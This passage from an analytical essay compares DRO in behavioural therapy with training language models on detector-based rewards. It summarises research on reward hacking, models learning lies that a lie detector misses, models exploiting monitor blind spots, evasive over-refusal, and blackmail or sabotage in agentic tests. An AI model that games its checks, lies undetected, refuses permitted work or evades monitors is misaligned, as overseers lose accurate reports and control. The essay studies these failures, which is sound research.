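The experiments disagree about whether commission or omission errors are worse. Hronek and Kestner concluded that commission errors were worse. O'Neill (2025) also compared the two directly in a dissertation, *Effects of Treatment Integrity Level and Error Type on DRO Efficacy*, and found that omission errors did slightly more harm than commission errors, and that combined errors did the most.

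The payoffs can't explain O'Neill's ranking, because clicks never earn points under omission errors. But when points for waiting become scarce, people may start clicking again to see whether the rules have changed. This extinction-induced variability should fade if the clicks keep earning nothing, whereas clicking that earns points should continue. The disagreement may therefore depend partly on how long each phase lasted.

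Research on DRA supports Hronek and Kestner's ranking. In St. Peter Pipkin, Vollmer and Sloman's *Effects of treatment integrity failures during differential reinforcement of alternative behavior* (2010), students pressed one button for the target response and another for the alternative. The target response stayed rare at every level of omission errors. With commission errors, alone or combined with omissions, DRA worked at 60 percent fidelity and above but failed at 40 and 20 percent. A teacher who can't get everything right should probably focus mostly on not rewarding the target response, though forgotten tokens also weaken DRO for some people.

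### When nobody sees the response

The computer in these experiments detected every click, and all the commission errors rewarded clicks directly. A teacher who overlooks a hit makes a different mistake. She scores the interval as free of hitting and gives the token at the end, perhaps several seconds after the hit. O'Neill and colleagues name this error and recommend that researchers study it, but they did not test it.

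A hit that the teacher misses neither delays the next token nor brings it sooner. The girl in the earlier example hits at random, about five times a minute, under a 10-second resetting DRO. If the teacher overlooks half of her hits, only the other half restart the timer, and λ in the formula falls from 1/12 to 1/24.

| Hits the teacher misses | Tokens a minute if the girl keeps hitting | Tokens a minute if she stops | Gain from stopping |
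|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8 | 6 | 2.2 |
| Half | 4.8 | 6 | 1.2 |
| All | 6 | 6 | 0 |

As the teacher misses more hits, the girl has less to gain by stopping, but she never earns more tokens by hitting than by not hitting. At worst, she gets tokens on a time-based schedule, whether or not she hits. In O'Neill and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the errors made clicking the better choice when fidelity was 40 percent or below, so their results are a poor guide to how much overlooked behavior a DRO program can tolerate.

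Overlooked hits can still do harm. A token may arrive just after one and help maintain a habit with a long history of reinforcement, as free food seems to have done for lever pressing in Davis and Bitterman's yoked rats. Hitting may also still get the girl what it always did, such as a reaction from the child she hit. If so, she has good reason to continue when tokens come whether or not she hits.

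The calculation also assumes that every hit is equally likely to escape notice. Suppose the teacher sees every hit in the open and none under the table. Only hits in the open then delay the girl's tokens. If classmates react to both, she has a reason to move her hitting under the table, and if she does, the teacher's records will show a successful treatment. The students in Repp and colleagues' experiment had a similar opportunity, since they knew when the teacher would look. Random lapses weaken DRO, and predictable ones can also teach the learner where the target response goes unnoticed. Training a language model with an imperfect detector carries the same risk.

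### Rewarding an accurate record

Learners can keep the record themselves so that an adult doesn't have to watch constantly. But a child who earns food whenever he reports no stereotypy may learn to report none even when it occurs. An adult could instead reward him for recording accurately, whatever he has to report.

*An Investigation into the Efficacy of Self-Monitoring*, published in October 2026, compared rewarding boys for not engaging in stereotypy with rewarding them for recording it accurately. The researchers taught three boys with autism, aged 6 to 14, to mark on a sheet whether they had engaged in stereotypy in each 30-second interval. In the DRO condition, a boy earned a bite of food and praise if an observer had seen no stereotypy. In the accuracy condition, he earned them if his mark agreed with the observer's, even if he had engaged in stereotypy the whole time. The researchers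 chose boys whose stereotypy was not dangerous because they worried that giving food for accurate recording might accidentally strengthen the stereotypy.

Alex, a 14-year-old who recited lines from television shows, did what was rewarded under each rule. Under DRO, his stereotypy varied widely but fell to zero by the end. When the rewards depended on accurate recording instead, he recorded almost perfectly and engaged in stereotypy in at least 90 percent of intervals. Food now regularly followed his reciting, but it is unclear from the study whether this strengthened the habit, because his stereotypy was already high in baseline and had little room to rise.

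The researchers then mixed the rules, so that in each five-minute session five of the ten intervals followed the DRO rule and five followed the accuracy rule, in an unpredictable order and with no signal. If Alex recorded his behavior honestly, he would have earned five rewards by reciting throughout and ten by refraining. His stereotypy began at 100 percent of intervals and fell to zero. It rose when the researchers returned to the accuracy rule and fell to zero again when they brought back the mixture. His records stayed accurate throughout.

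As with irregular momentary checks, Alex could not tell when stereotypy would lose him food. But in the mixed condition he also received all his food at the end of the session, rather than after each interval as in the other conditions. That delay might itself make it harder to work out which rule applies, so the unpredictable order may not fully explain the result.

The other two boys, Jack and Jim, engaged in little stereotypy once they had learned to monitor themselves, even when the rewards depended only on accuracy. Their records looked accurate, with Jack scoring 80 to 90 percent in the accuracy condition. But across the study, Jack correctly recorded none of the intervals in which he engaged in stereotypy. Jim correctly recorded only 12.5 percent of his, compared with 95.6 percent for Alex.

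Overall accuracy is a misleading measure when the behavior is rare. If stereotypy occurs in one interval out of ten, a boy can score 90 percent by marking "no" every time. He then earns food only for intervals without stereotypy, so the accuracy rule has unintentionally become DRO. This could help explain why Jack and Jim's stereotypy stayed low. The researchers similarly suggest that the boys may have found it easiest to avoid stereotypy and always record its absence.

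The study presents the mixed schedule as a way to reduce the watching that DRO requires, but the schedule did not reduce it in the experiment. An observer had to know, for every interval, whether stereotypy had occurred, either to apply the DRO rule or to check the boy's mark. A teacher could save time by checking a random sample of intervals and trusting the child's record for the rest, but she would need to count how often he records his own stereotypy when it occurs. Jack marked "no" whatever he did, so she could not rely on a record like his.

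## What a reward for no detected misbehavior does in reinforcement learning

Like the teacher who can't see under the table, developers who train language models can withhold a reward only for misbehavior they detect. Their training methods follow explicit formulas, so we can calculate how a reward for apparent good behavior affects everything else a model might do.

A language model is a program that writes text one *token* at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token and picks one at random according to those probabilities. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, a very large set of adjustable numbers. Developers first adjust these by training the model to predict existing text. Many then use *reinforcement learning*, in which the model receives a task, such as repairing a faulty program, and writes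 one or more outputs. A program, a person or another model gives each output a number, called the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make outputs with higher rewards more probable, and the reward affects the model only through these adjustments.

A *detector* is any test, classifier, model or person that labels each output as misbehavior or clean during training. One detector might check whether the model altered the tests its program had to pass. Another might be a second language model that reads the output for signs of deception. The closest equivalent of DRO gives a reward of 1 to every output the detector labels clean and 0 to the rest, regardless of what else the output contains.

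### How a policy gradient works

A model's *policy* is the set of probabilities with which it produces its possible outputs. Policy gradients are a family of training methods that raise the probability of sampled outputs in proportion to how far their reward exceeds the average. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the algorithms called REINFORCE, which change each parameter after a trial by

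learning rate × (reward − baseline) × eligibility

The learning rate sets the size of the step. The baseline is a comparison level, such as the average of recent rewards. The eligibility measures how much a small increase in the parameter would raise the log probability of the output the model just produced. A reward above the baseline therefore makes that output more probable, and one below the baseline makes it less probable. Williams proved that the average change moves the parameters in a direction that increases the expected reward.

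To see what this does to different kinds of behavior, suppose that a model has only a few behaviors and one adjustable score, θ(a), for each behavior a. The *softmax* function turns the scores into probabilities:

π(a) = e^θ(a) / Σ e^θ(b)

where the sum runs over all the behaviors b. In this case, the eligibility of θ(a) is 1 − π(a) when the model produces a, and −π(a) when it produces anything else. Let R(a) be the average reward for behavior a, J the average reward over all behaviors, and B the baseline. Leaving out the learning rate, the expected change in θ(a) is the sum of two parts. The trials in which the model produces a contribute

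π(a) × (R(a) − B) × (1 − π(a))

and the trials in which it produces something else contribute

−π(a) × [J − B − π(a)(R(a) − B)]

When we add them, the baseline cancels and leaves

π(a)(R(a) − J)

*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) gives the same expression. A behavior's score rises if the behavior earns more than the average reward and falls if it earns less, and the scores of common behaviors change faster than those of rare ones.

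The expression also connects policy gradients to the dispute about contiguity and contingency in animals. J is a mixture of what a earns and what everything else earns, so we can rewrite the expected change as

π(a)(1 − π(a)) × (average reward with a − average reward without a)

When rewards are 0 or 1, the last factor is the contingency strength from the classroom example, so a policy gradient responds, on average, to contingency. If the girl had been a model trained this way, the expected change in her spitting would have been zero, however many tokens happened to coincide with it.

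### Rewarding whatever looks clean

Suppose developers ask a model to repair a program. It does honest work 50 percent of the time, gives an evasive refusal 20 percent of the time, cheats in a way the detector always catches 25 percent of the time, and cheats in a way the detector never catches 5 percent of the time. If an output gets a reward of 1 when the detector flags nothing and 0 otherwise, the expected reward J is 0.75.

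| Behavior | Probability | Reward | Expected change in score | Share after keeping only clean outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 50% | 1 | +0.125 | 66.7% |
| Evasive refusal | 20% | 1 | +0.05 | 26.7% |
| Detectable cheating | 25% | 0 | −0.1875 | 0% |
| Undetectable cheating | 5% | 1 | +0.0125 | 6.7% |

The last column describes a different method, in which developers discard the flagged outputs and train the model to imitate the rest. If the model imitates them perfectly, every unflagged behavior becomes a third more common, including refusal and undetectable cheating. Total cheating falls from 30 to 6.7 percent. But the detector no longer flags any cheating, so developers can't use it to find the cheating that remains.

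Under the policy gradient, the score for undetectable cheating also rises, but its probability falls slightly because probabilities depend on relative scores, and the score for honest work rises ten times as much. If we repeat the expected update in very small steps until detectable cheating is down to 1 percent, honest work reaches about 87 percent, refusal falls to about 10 percent and undetectable cheating falls to just under 2 percent. Honest work comes out ahead only because it was more common to begin with. If we swapped the starting probabilities of honest work and undetectable cheating, undetectable cheating would reach about 87 percent instead.

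Researchers disagree about which pattern better describes the methods that developers use. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) finds that under group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common policy gradient method, the rewarded behavior with the highest starting probability eventually displaces the others. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2026) finds that GRPO preserves the proportions among rewarded behaviors, apart from random fluctuations. The papers disagree largely because they model an update differently. *Rate or Fate?* applies it to the scores, which gives common behaviors an extra advantage, while *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* applies it directly to the probabilities.

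Neither analysis settles what a real language model will do, because its outputs share parameters instead of having separate scores. An update that makes one kind of output more probable can therefore change the probability of others that the model never produced in training. In both analyses, though, a reward for no detected misbehavior gives undetectable cheating the same reward as honest work.

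### Requiring success as well

A model that refuses every task would earn the maximum reward in this example, so developers are likely to require that the output also succeed. Suppose that honest work succeeds 60 percent of the time, refusal never succeeds, and cheating always appears to succeed. An output now earns 1 only if it is clean and successful, and J is 0.35.

| Behavior | Probability | Average reward | Expected change in score | Share after keeping only rewarded outputs |
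|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 50% | 0.6 | +0.125 | 85.7% |
| Evasive refusal | 20% | 0 | −0.07 | 0% |
| Detectable cheating | 25% | 0 | −0.0875 | 0% |
| Undetectable cheating | 5% | 1 | +0.0325 | 14.3% |

The new rule solves the problem of refusals but gives undetectable cheating the highest reward. Honest work still gains more at first because it is ten times as common. As its share of outputs grows, the average reward rises toward the reward for honest work, and its advantage disappears. Once honest work makes up 95 percent of outputs and undetectable cheating the other 5 percent, the average reward J is 0.62. This is more than the reward for honest work, so the score for honest work falls while the score for cheating rises.

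Mei and colleagues proved that repeated expected updates of this kind eventually lead to the behavior with the highest reward, as long as every behavior starts with some probability. This can be very slow if that behavior starts out rare. Keeping only rewarded outputs would be faster in this example. Each round would multiply the ratio of undetectable cheating to honest work by 1/0.6, so cheating would make up 56 percent of outputs after five rounds.

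Most detectors catch a given kind of cheating some of the time. If a detector catches it with probability d, it earns 1 − d on average, which is more than honest work earns when

1 − d > 0.6, or d < 0.4

The threshold is higher for harder tasks. If honest work succeeded only 10 percent of the time, cheating would earn more reward than honest work unless the detector caught at least 90 percent of it. False alarms also raise the threshold. If the detector wrongly flagged a tenth of honest outputs, honest work would earn 0.54 on the original task, and cheating would earn more whenever d was below 0.46.

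If the reward requires only that no misbehavior is detected, honest work earns 1 and cheating earns an average of 1 − d, where d is the probability of detection, so cheating never earns more. This is like the case of a teacher who overlooks hits, since the girl never earned more tokens by hitting than by stopping. Requiring success changes the incentive, much as giving points for clicks did in the study by O'Neill and colleagues.

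### When every output is clean

If every behavior earns the same reward c, then J is also c, and the expected change is

π(a)(c − c) = 0

for all of them. Under a reward for being clean, systematic strengthening therefore stops once everything the model produces is clean. Before that, undetectable cheating gains only by comparison with detectable cheating, just as the useless button in the student's session had a small advantage only while she was still clicking the target.

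Even when the expected change is zero, a particular training run can change the probabilities, because it uses a limited number of samples. Suppose that detectable cheating has disappeared, leaving the other behaviors with the shares in the last column of the first table. If the baseline is zero, every output gets a reward of 1, which raises its own score. Undetectable cheating comes up one time in 15, and when it does, its score rises by 0.93 times the learning rate. Each of the other 14 times, its score falls by 0.07 times the learning rate. These changes cancel on average, but a few early appearances would make undetectable cheating more likely to appear again.

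This random drift is the closest formal counterpart of adventitious reinforcement. Different training runs can settle on different behaviors, as Skinner thought his pigeons had. Rad and colleagues compare it to genetic drift, in which a gene can spread through a small population by luck. They calculate that the random fluctuations shrink roughly with the square root of the number of samples, so four times as many samples would roughly halve them.

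*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves that, when several behaviors earn the same reward and one earns nothing, both REINFORCE and GRPO eventually settle on a single rewarded behavior. The proof assumes small steps and unlimited training. If chance alone determined which behavior that was, each one's probability would equal its starting share, because its expected share would never change. Training would then settle on honest work in ten runs out of 15, refusal in four and undetectable cheating in one. If common behaviors also have a systematic advantage, as Rad and colleagues find, training would settle on cheating less often.

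### How comparing outputs limits the drift

In practice, developers can reduce this drift by choosing a better baseline. GRPO does so by having the model write a group of outputs for the same task and comparing each with the others. According to a textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method first appeared in a paper called DeepSeekMath, and DeepSeek then used it for its V3 and R1 models. Work on it has continued into October 2026. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system derived from it, gives the *advantage* of output i as

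Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

An output with a positive advantage becomes more probable. In a group of eight with six clean outputs and two caught cheats, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each clean output has an advantage of about +0.58, and each caught cheat about −1.73. If only one of the eight is a caught cheat, its advantage is about −2.65, so the method penalizes each caught cheat more when caught cheats are rarer within a group.

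If all eight outputs in a group are clean, every advantage is zero and the reward does not change the model. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on imperfect reward checks, notes that such groups are common even when the check is correct. In the example, about 10 percent of groups would be entirely clean at the start, rising to about 92 percent once detectable cheating had fallen to 1 percent. Most random drift under GRPO should therefore happen while the model is still being caught cheating.

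By chance, about a third of groups of eight would contain at least one undetectable cheat. In those groups, undetectable cheats would make up at least 12.5 percent of the outputs, compared with 5 percent overall. In a mixed group, each one gets the same positive advantage as the honest outputs. The other two thirds of groups contain no undetectable cheats to reinforce. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports a related result, that a rewarded output is more likely to gain probability if it was already probable before training.

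Many methods also add a *KL penalty*, which discourages the model from moving far from its starting probabilities. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* proves that if REINFORCE converges under this penalty, equally rewarded behaviors keep their original proportions. In the example, the model would still produce ten honest outputs and four refusals for every undetectable cheat. The penalty would prevent cheating from taking over by chance, but it would also prevent honest work from replacing the cheating.

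### Where the comparison with DRO holds

Like DRO, a reward for outputs with no detected misbehavior doesn't specify what the learner should do instead, so a model can earn it by doing the task or by refusing. Adding a requirement for success resembles DRA because it specifies something the developers want, but it works only if the check can distinguish real success from apparent success. Similarly, a teacher who rewards finished worksheets may reward students who copied the answers.

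In both cases, reinforcement can also only strengthen behavior that sometimes occurs. A token can't strengthen drawing in a child who never draws, and Rad and colleagues show that training in their model can't create a behavior whose starting probability is zero. If a model has no chance of solving a task honestly, rewarding honest solutions will not teach it to.

### Where the comparison breaks down

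The comparison is weaker once the learner has stopped misbehaving. The girl still receives tokens after she stops hitting, and nobody has shown that the tokens then stop affecting her other behavior. In policy gradient training, the average reward rises as the model improves, and a reward equal to the average has no expected effect.

For the same reason, rewarding clean outputs is mathematically equivalent to penalizing caught cheats. If clean outputs earn 0 and caught cheats earn −1, every reward and J fall by 1, so the expected changes in the first table stay the same. A child, however, may experience earning a token for not hitting very differently from losing one for hitting.

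The boy who scratched himself became upset when he missed a token, and a child whose tokens stop altogether may start hitting again. Nothing in the update rule corresponds to either reaction. A missed reward only makes the caught cheat less probable. If every reward dropped to zero, the expected change would also be zero, and the model would on average keep its habits. The side effects that clinicians attribute to extinction therefore provide little basis for predicting what a model will do.

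With animals and children, a reward is usually thought to act most strongly on whatever came just before it. In REINFORCE, a single reward at the end of a task applies to every step that led to it, and *OR Else* (2026) explains that GRPO likewise assigns one value to all the tokens in an output. If a model writes two thousand tokens of careful work that include a false claim to have run the tests, and the detector labels the output clean and its reward is above the group's average, the false claim gets the same credit as the rest of the work, wherever it appears. Over many outputs, the claim should become systematically more common only if outputs that contain it get higher rewards than outputs that don't. An irrelevant habit can still spread for a while if it happens to appear in outputs with above-average rewards.

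The most important difference is that reinforcement under a DRO rule depends on whether the behavior occurred, while a detector-based reward depends on whether the detector flagged it. A teacher who gives a child a token because she didn't notice him hitting someone has misapplied her own rule, but a training algorithm that rewards a model for cheating the detector missed is working as designed.

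The harm from missed cheating depends on how the misses are distributed. Rad and colleagues assume that a checker accepts every kind of incorrect output at the same rate. In their analysis, incorrect outputs disappear as long as the checker accepts correct ones more often, and the checker's errors only slow this down. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports broadly consistent results from a test with weak checks of computer code, in which the share of wrongly accepted solutions stayed flat or fell.

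The detector in the worked example misses a sixth of all cheating, and it misses the same kind every time. That kind earns 1, while honest work earns 0.6, so it eventually displaces honest work. If the misses were spread at random across both kinds of cheating, each would earn only about 0.17 when success is also required, and both would decline. Developers therefore can't tell from the proportion of cheating a detector catches at the start of training whether training will eliminate cheating or concentrate it where the detector doesn't work.

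## Experiments that rewarded language models for clean behavior

In theory, a developer who rewards clean outputs should get more of everything the detector passes, including refusals and undetected cheating. Some experiments with language models test parts of this prediction, but none appears to have used reinforcement learning to reward only the absence of an unwanted behavior, as a teacher does in DRO. Their rewards usually also depend on success at a task or on how much a reader would like the answer. In the two experiments closest to DRO, researchers discarded every output that contained the unwanted behavior and trained a model to imitate the rest.

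### Keeping only the clean outputs

*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner, 2025) studied *reward hacking*, in which a model does well on a measure of success by exploiting a flaw in it. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, programming problems with tests for its programs to pass. One test in each problem was wrong. For example, one test required the smallest of 10, 20 and 0 to be 20. A correct program would fail that test, so the model could pass it only by special-casing, which means writing in the wrong answer for those particular numbers.

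Azarbal and colleagues first had the model write programs under a system prompt (standing instructions) to pass the tests even if it had to special-case them. The model special-cased in 28 percent of its outputs. The researchers used another language model to find and remove these programs, then checked by hand and caught two or three it had missed. Finally, they trained the model on the 146 clean outputs without the system prompt.

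The trained model special-cased significantly more often than the baseline on new problems of the same kind, although none of its training examples contained a special-cased program. Special-casing fell when the researchers left the system prompt in place during training.

They attribute this to the reasoning that the model wrote before each program. The model mentioned the tests in half of these passages, stated an intention to pass them in 32 percent, and noted that one was wrong in 20 percent. In the problem about the smallest number, it wrote about working around the faulty test and then produced a correct program. The filter checked only the program, so the reasoning passed along with it. The system prompt had encouraged such reasoning, so the training outputs probably contained more of it than the model would have written without the prompt. Like the girl's spitting, the reasoning came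 with the rewarded behavior and the rule did not cover it, but here the pairing was not accidental.

The researchers also considered *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though those outputs show no visible sign of it. If that were the whole explanation, the effect should not carry over to a different base model. They trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's outputs to test this. Special-casing rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already special-cased often. In every model, removing the system prompt led to more special-casing than keeping it, so subliminal learning can't be the whole explanation.

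Training on the programs without the reasoning would be a more direct test, as readers suggested and Azarbal agreed. The researchers tried only two versions of one kind of task. They think this effect is almost certainly not why today's leading models hack rewards.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, used a similar method to make Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 behave better. They tested it on fictional dilemmas in which it could reach a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. They then generated about 10,000 transcripts of similar dilemmas, used a language model to keep only those in which the assistant had not misbehaved, and trained on them. In another version, they added system prompt instructions on topics such as honesty and respect for rules, then removed those instructions before training.

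| Transcripts used for training | Misbehavior on the test dilemmas |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Filtered only for not misbehaving | 15% |
| Same filter, written under the best added instructions | About 3% |
| Same method, with about three times as much text | About 1% |

All the training transcripts had passed a check that the assistant did not misbehave, but they differed in what else it wrote. The assistant was more likely to explain its ethical reasons when given the added instructions, whereas without them it often ignored the chance to misbehave. A check only for misbehavior could not have distinguished the more useful transcripts from the less useful ones. Training on filtered transcripts produced without the instructions still reduced misbehavior by about a third.

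### Evasive answers

Evasion is the clearest unwanted by-product of rewarding clean outputs, and it doesn't depend on chance, because a refusal always counts as harmless.

In 2022, Anthropic encountered this problem in an assistant it had trained on people's choices between pairs of responses, with some people judging helpfulness and others harmlessness. Bai and colleagues reported in *Constitutional AI* that the assistant often became evasive, and that one objectionable question could leave it evasive for the rest of a conversation. They attributed this to crowdworkers rewarding evasive answers to harmful requests. For those requests, the crowdworkers came close to rewarding the mere absence of harmful content, although the assistant also earned rewards for being helpful elsewhere. Better detection of harmful content would not have solved the problem, because the crowdworkers could already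 read the whole answer.

OpenAI later changed what the reward measures. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a reward that decreases in proportion to the severity of unsafe output and increases with helpfulness, including indirect help such as pointing the user to a safer way of reaching the same goal. The grader has to judge both safety and helpfulness from the output.

Suppose the reward is a safety score multiplied by a helpfulness score, each between 0 and 1. A bare refusal might score 1 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness, and receive a reward of 0.1. General advice that leaves out dangerous details might score 1 and 0.6, and receive a reward of 0.6. If the reward covered safety alone, both answers would receive 1, and the reward would not favor the more helpful one.

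OpenAI reports that the new training made models safer on dual-use requests, whose answers could serve harmless or harmful purposes. It also reports that the remaining failures were less severe and that helpfulness rose substantially. Part of the evidence compares GPT-5, which OpenAI trained this way, with its older model o3. The two models differ in many other ways, so the controlled experiments are better evidence that the reward caused the improvements.

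Other researchers have kept refusals but tried to improve them. *ALTSTEER* (2026) proposes a way to steer a model's refusals toward explanations and constructive alternatives without changing which requests count as acceptable.

### Training with a lie detector

A lie can be harder for a reader to notice than a refusal. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested what happens when a detector misses some lies and those lies earn high rewards. They built a set of about 65,000 questions, each with background information, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, an executive asks an app's assistant whether anything unusual has happened. According to the background information, the app recommended unsuitable content to underage users, but the deceptive answer denies any problem.

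Cundy and Gleave trained the detector on 5 percent of the examples. It used the model's *activations*, the numbers that the model computes as it processes text, rather than the wording of an answer alone. An undetected lie received a reward of 2, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1. These values represent human raters who prefer a pleasing lie unless something warns them. The scheme favors lying whenever the detector misses it, so it is a harsher test than DRO and differs from rewarding the absence of lies, either alone or combined with success.

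Cundy and Gleave used the values to label which answer in each pair a rater would prefer. An undetected lie beat the truth about 73 percent of the time. They report that a detected lie did so 5 percent of the time, although their formula gives about 12 percent. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small model from Meta, with either GRPO or *direct preference optimization* (DPO). Under GRPO, the model wrote its own answers, and a second model trained on the labels scored them. Under DPO, the model learned from the labeled pairs without writing any answers.

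| Training method | Share of lies the detector caught | Lies after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |

Across the experiments, models trained with GRPO lied more than 85 percent of the time when the detector caught fewer than about 70 to 75 percent of lies. Models trained with DPO lied less than 25 percent of the time with realistic detectors.

The average reward for lying does not explain the GRPO result. If the detector catches a share d of all lies, a lie earns on average

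2(1 − d) − d = 2 − 3d

A truthful answer earns 1, so an average lie earns more only if d is below one third. At 57 percent detection, an average lie earns 0.29. The GRPO model lied anyway, and the detector missed almost all its lies. The model must have moved toward the kinds of lie that the detector tends to miss, which earn close to 2. The undetectable cheating in the worked example became more common for the same reason.

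A model trained with DPO can't try several lies and find out which ones score well. Cundy and Gleave suggest that this is why it largely failed to adapt its answers to the detector. Their experiment with the KL penalty, which holds a model near its starting behavior, fits this explanation. When the detector caught around 70 percent of lies, a strong penalty brought lying close to zero, while with a weak one about 90 percent of answers were undetected lies. At one very weak setting, every answer began with the same stock phrase about responding with caution. The phrase probably spread because answers in that form scored well, although it resembles one of Skinner's arbitrary routines.

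The detector gave many of the lies much higher scores than it gave truthful answers, though still below the threshold for a warning. A lower threshold would have caught many of them but caused more false alarms. Cundy and Gleave recommend detectors that catch more than 90 percent of lies, a strong penalty, methods like DPO, and a separate monitor that is not used in training.

Their results come from a single set of questions and from models of up to eight billion parameters that already tended to be honest. The questions also had no measure of how well an answer solved a user's problem. If they had, a lie might have to be useful as well as undetected to be rewarded, so the detection rate at which lying takes over could be different.

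### Checks with a consistent blind spot

If a flawed check causes the failure, the same training should work with an accurate one. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) compared the two using a model that had to explain decisions by citing the features behind them. With an exact reward for good explanations, 150 training steps raised the model's score on cases it had not seen in training from 0.731 to 0.838 in one run and 0.905 in another.

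One of the flawed checks tested only whether the cited features were sufficient to produce the decision. Such a check never penalizes extra features, and the model began to cite unnecessary ones. One explanation from late in training cited eight features when three determined the decision. Word counts stayed normal, so a developer watching for long answers would have missed the padding.

Another reward depended only on the final outcome. It gave the model no learning signal in 137 of the 150 steps, probably because the outputs being compared had all earned the same reward. The true score ended at 0.714, slightly below where it began. A fourth kind of gap between check and goal did no harm. These checks measured quality, not misbehavior, but the padding shows how a model can exploit what a check leaves out without any revealing change in the measured reward.

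*Steering RL Training* comes closer to rewarding models for succeeding at a task without the unwanted behavior. The researchers trained models on coding tasks, used monitors to look for reward hacking, and either penalized the flagged outputs or screened them out of training. Penalties reduced hacking more than screening did, but they hurt coding performance more when the monitors were inaccurate.

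Both findings make sense under a policy gradient. A penalty makes a flagged output less probable, whereas screening leaves it out of the update. If the monitor flags honest work by mistake, the penalty makes that work less probable too, while screening only excludes it from training. In some runs the model learned to exploit flaws in the monitor. Results varied enough between runs that the researchers call repeated runs critical, which is a reason for caution about any experiment with only one or two runs.

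*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) argues that developers can't detect such exploitation from training records alone. A check could approve exactly the same outputs in two situations, with a certain group of those outputs being correct in one and hacks in the other. Training depends only on the check's verdicts, so the rewards, probabilities and parameter changes would be identical in both. No analysis of those numbers could tell the situations apart, even if the developer logged everything.

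The argument applies only when nobody adds other information about which outputs are correct. A person who reads some of the outputs and knows the right answers can distinguish correct outputs from incorrect ones that earn the same reward, as a second adult in a classroom can catch hidden misbehavior by watching under the table.

### Rewards that ignore the answer

The experiments so far gave rewards that depended on the model's behavior. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues tried something closer to a time-based schedule, with no detector and no requirement that any behavior be absent. According to *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), they found that math models could become much more accurate even when rewards were random or were given for wrong answers.

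Their main example was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model from Alibaba. Random rewards raised its score on MATH-500, a set of math problems, by about 21 percentage points, compared with 29 for rewarding correct answers. Before this training, the model worked through problems in computer code, which it could not run, in 65 percent of its answers. That share rose to more than 90 percent. Other families of models often gained nothing from random rewards.

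A random reward doesn't depend on what the model does, so the expected change under a plain policy gradient is zero. The observed change is likely due to *clipping*, a rule in GRPO that limits how far an update can move each token's probability. Suppose the limit is 20 percent of the token's current probability in either direction. A token with a probability of 90 percent can't reach the upper limit of 108 percent, so clipping restricts only downward pushes, which stop at 72 percent. A token with a probability of 2 percent is limited in both directions, at 2.4 and 1.6 percent. Random rewards can therefore favor what the model already does often.

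Other researchers have challenged the gain in accuracy. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that the Qwen model had probably seen the test problems during its earlier training, and that the rewards helped it recall the answers. The researchers rewarded answers at random half the time in one condition and rewarded only wrong answers in another. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only accurate rewards brought steady improvement.

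*Spurious Rewards Paradox* also favors memorization as the explanation and looks for it inside the model. However, it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterward. Better reasoning could produce the same change, so the study assumes part of what it sets out to show.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) concludes instead that memorization can't explain its results, since its training data do not appear among the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math. The researchers argue that under random rewards, clipping mainly changes how concentrated the model's choices are and adds no information about which answers are right.

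The dispute is mostly about why accuracy rose. The growth of the coding habit matters more here because the rewards were unrelated to it. That growth resembles the rise in a useless response among some students under DRO, but it fits Skinner's account poorly, because accidental reinforcement should strengthen different habits in different runs, while clipping consistently favors the habit that was strongest at the start.

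A reward can also depend only on the form of an answer. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model answered questions about charts and earned rewards only for using the right format. Its reward rose to 4.7 times the starting level, while its accuracy rose to only 1.1 times. For each unit of reward, accuracy improved about a quarter as much as when the answer's content affected the reward. As with DRO, the model could fully satisfy the rule without doing the task well.

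### Clean in chat, unsafe elsewhere

A detector can work well and still cover too few situations. The best-known example is a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, which Anthropic published in November 2025. As Golechha, Black and Bloom recount in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, language models that learned to hack rewards on Anthropic's coding tasks also began to misbehave in unrelated ways. After the company gave the models safety training on ordinary chat prompts, they behaved well in chat tests but still misbehaved in *agentic* tasks, where they took actions with software tools.

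The safety training rewarded good answers in general, not just the absence of misbehavior, and its graders saw only conversations. The result is similar to a child's hitting stopping in the classroom but not on the playground. This result doesn't show that the safety training caused the misbehavior in agentic tasks, since the reward hacking came first.

Kutasov and colleagues similarly concluded that Claude 4 resorted to blackmail in agentic tests largely because nearly all its harmlessness training had consisted of chats without tools. When they added tool descriptions to the training chats, misbehavior on the agentic tests fell faster, even though the tools were useless for the requests. The improvement was small but significant.

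They also found that training on dilemmas much like the test can make the test misleading. The training lowered the misbehavior the test measured, but not misbehavior on a separate automated audit. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such dilemmas, and the model then almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. In situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such dilemmas.

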